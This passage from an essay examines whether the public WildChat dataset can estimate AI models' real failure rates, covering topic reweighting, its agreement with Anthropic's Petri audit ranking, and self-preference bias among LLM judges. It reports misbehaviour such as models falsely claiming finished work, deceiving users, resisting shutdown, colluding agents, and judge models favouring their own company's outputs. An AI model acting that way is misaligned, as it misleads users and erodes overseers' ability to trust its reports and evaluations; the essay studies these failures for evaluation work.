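An evaluator who knows each topic's share of real traffic can correct for WildChat's different topic mix by measuring the failure rate within each WildChat topic and averaging those rates, weighted by the real shares. This is equivalent to weighting each WildChat conversation by its topic's real share divided by its WildChat share. OpenAI's Signals figures could supply the real shares. Ma and colleagues found that practical guidance was about half as common in WildChat as in Signals, so each practical guidance conversation would count about twice. Self-expression was more than twice as common in WildChat, so each self-expression conversation would count as slightly less than half a conversation.

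In the invented example, reweighting the three topics in the dataset raises the estimate for rude replies from 93 to 105.6, close to the true rate of 106. The estimate for false reports of finished work stays at 10 because the dataset contains no agent tasks, and reweighting can't add them.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states the two conditions for this kind of correction. The public dataset must include every kind of request found in the real traffic, and requests of the same kind must produce the same results in both. The second condition is doubtful when requests are grouped by topic label. A user in 2023 might have asked WildChat's chatbot for a short function, and a user today might ask for a whole application. Both requests would be labeled as code, but the second gives the model many more chances to claim that it has tested something it hasn't.

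Statisticians use the term "omitted variable" for a difference that the weights don't account for. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tries to calculate how much damage such differences could do. Suh and Chang found such differences in chat data when they matched public datasets by category.

Grouping requests by how likely they are to cause trouble might work better than grouping them by topic. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) did something similar with test questions, sorting them into ten groups by how well models answered them on average, then weighting the groups to restore the original balance of easy and hard questions. An outsider can't weight ChatGPT requests this way without knowing what share of its traffic falls in each group. OpenAI could publish those shares without releasing any conversations.

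Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier, because some conversations count more than others. With the weights in the example, 100,000 conversations are about as informative as 63,000 unweighted ones. The loss would be much greater for a topic that is common in real traffic but very rare in WildChat.

Adding other datasets can fill some of WildChat's gaps. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of models' behaviour, drew 91.3% of its conversations from WildChat and the rest from three public datasets with tool use or developer instructions. It also kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters, which removes most of the scripts. An evaluator could use such a mixture to look for failures in agent work, but an overall failure rate would mean little because the 8.7% from the other datasets isn't an estimate of how much agent work any company receives.

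WildChat-4.8M has more recent requests, but an evaluator would first have to remove those sent by scripts. One online agent appears to have supplied about 6% of the random English sample in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026).

Sheahan and Carroll used an unweighted random sample, so nobody knows whether reweighting would have brought WildChat's error closer to that of private data.

### The match with Petri's ranking

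Companies can't share their users' conversations with each other, so they could also use WildChat to compare their models. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Companies have different rules about what their models may do, so Sheahan and Carroll didn't give GPT-5.4 a list of failures.

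They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits. They took the Petri ranking from a chart in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), and inferred the names of some unlabeled models from release dates. For the 11 models in both rankings, the correlation was 0.97, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

Such close agreement is surprising because the tests are so different. The 181 scenarios in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which include collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics, are meant to tempt models into serious misbehaviour, while WildChat mostly consists of short, ordinary requests.

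Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and don't choose between them. A model may have a general tendency to behave well or badly that shows in ordinary conversations and also governs how it acts when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily with requests, in which case the agreement would be little evidence that WildChat can predict dangerous behaviour.

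The explanation based on everyday faults seems more likely, because a model has almost no chance to resist shutdown or undermine oversight when answering a short request for a story or a translation. Petri's overall score also combines very different kinds of behaviour. Anthropic found that GPT models were the least likely to take drastic action unprompted and that Grok 4 was unusually likely to deceive users. Comparing the WildChat results with each Petri score separately would show which kinds of misbehaviour the WildChat results predict.

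Differences in the models' ages could also explain much of the agreement. Leike describes large improvements during 2025 in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Any two tests that give newer models better scores will rank models similarly, even if they measure different things. Comparing models released in the same month would be a stricter check on the agreement.

#### An OpenAI model as the judge

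GPT-5.4 judged both OpenAI's models and their competitors, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's. They hid which model had written each reply, and when they repeated the test with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could easily share any such bias.

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't help much either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers ranked their own more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%.

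A judge can also favour other models from the same company. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open model families choose between pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that yes-or-no questions, like the one GPT-5.4 answered, reduce a model's bias toward its own output but don't eliminate it. On programming tests with objective answers, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. Such mistakes were rare, as 97% of its verdicts were correct. On more subjective medical criteria, it overrated itself by about four points compared with a panel of judges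 from several companies.

The agreement with Petri suggests that any favouritism did not greatly affect the order of the 11 models. If GPT-5.4 had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, those models should have ranked higher on WildChat than in Petri, unless Petri's judges had the same preference. Petri 2.0 averages the scores of judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which makes a shared preference less likely. The size of the gaps between companies is less certain than the order. A mixed panel would also be better for judging the WildChat replies.

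### Evidence from a single company

OpenAI appears to be the only company that has published a comparison between WildChat predictions and its own production failure rates. It could not check its ranking of other companies' models this way, because their real rates are private. Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models. The error could be larger for Anthropic, whose models do a lot of programming and agent work.

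Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to measure how well public data predict their models' failures. A company that already tracks its failure rates could run WildChat through its current model and publish how far the predicted rates are from the actual ones, without releasing any of its users' conversations.
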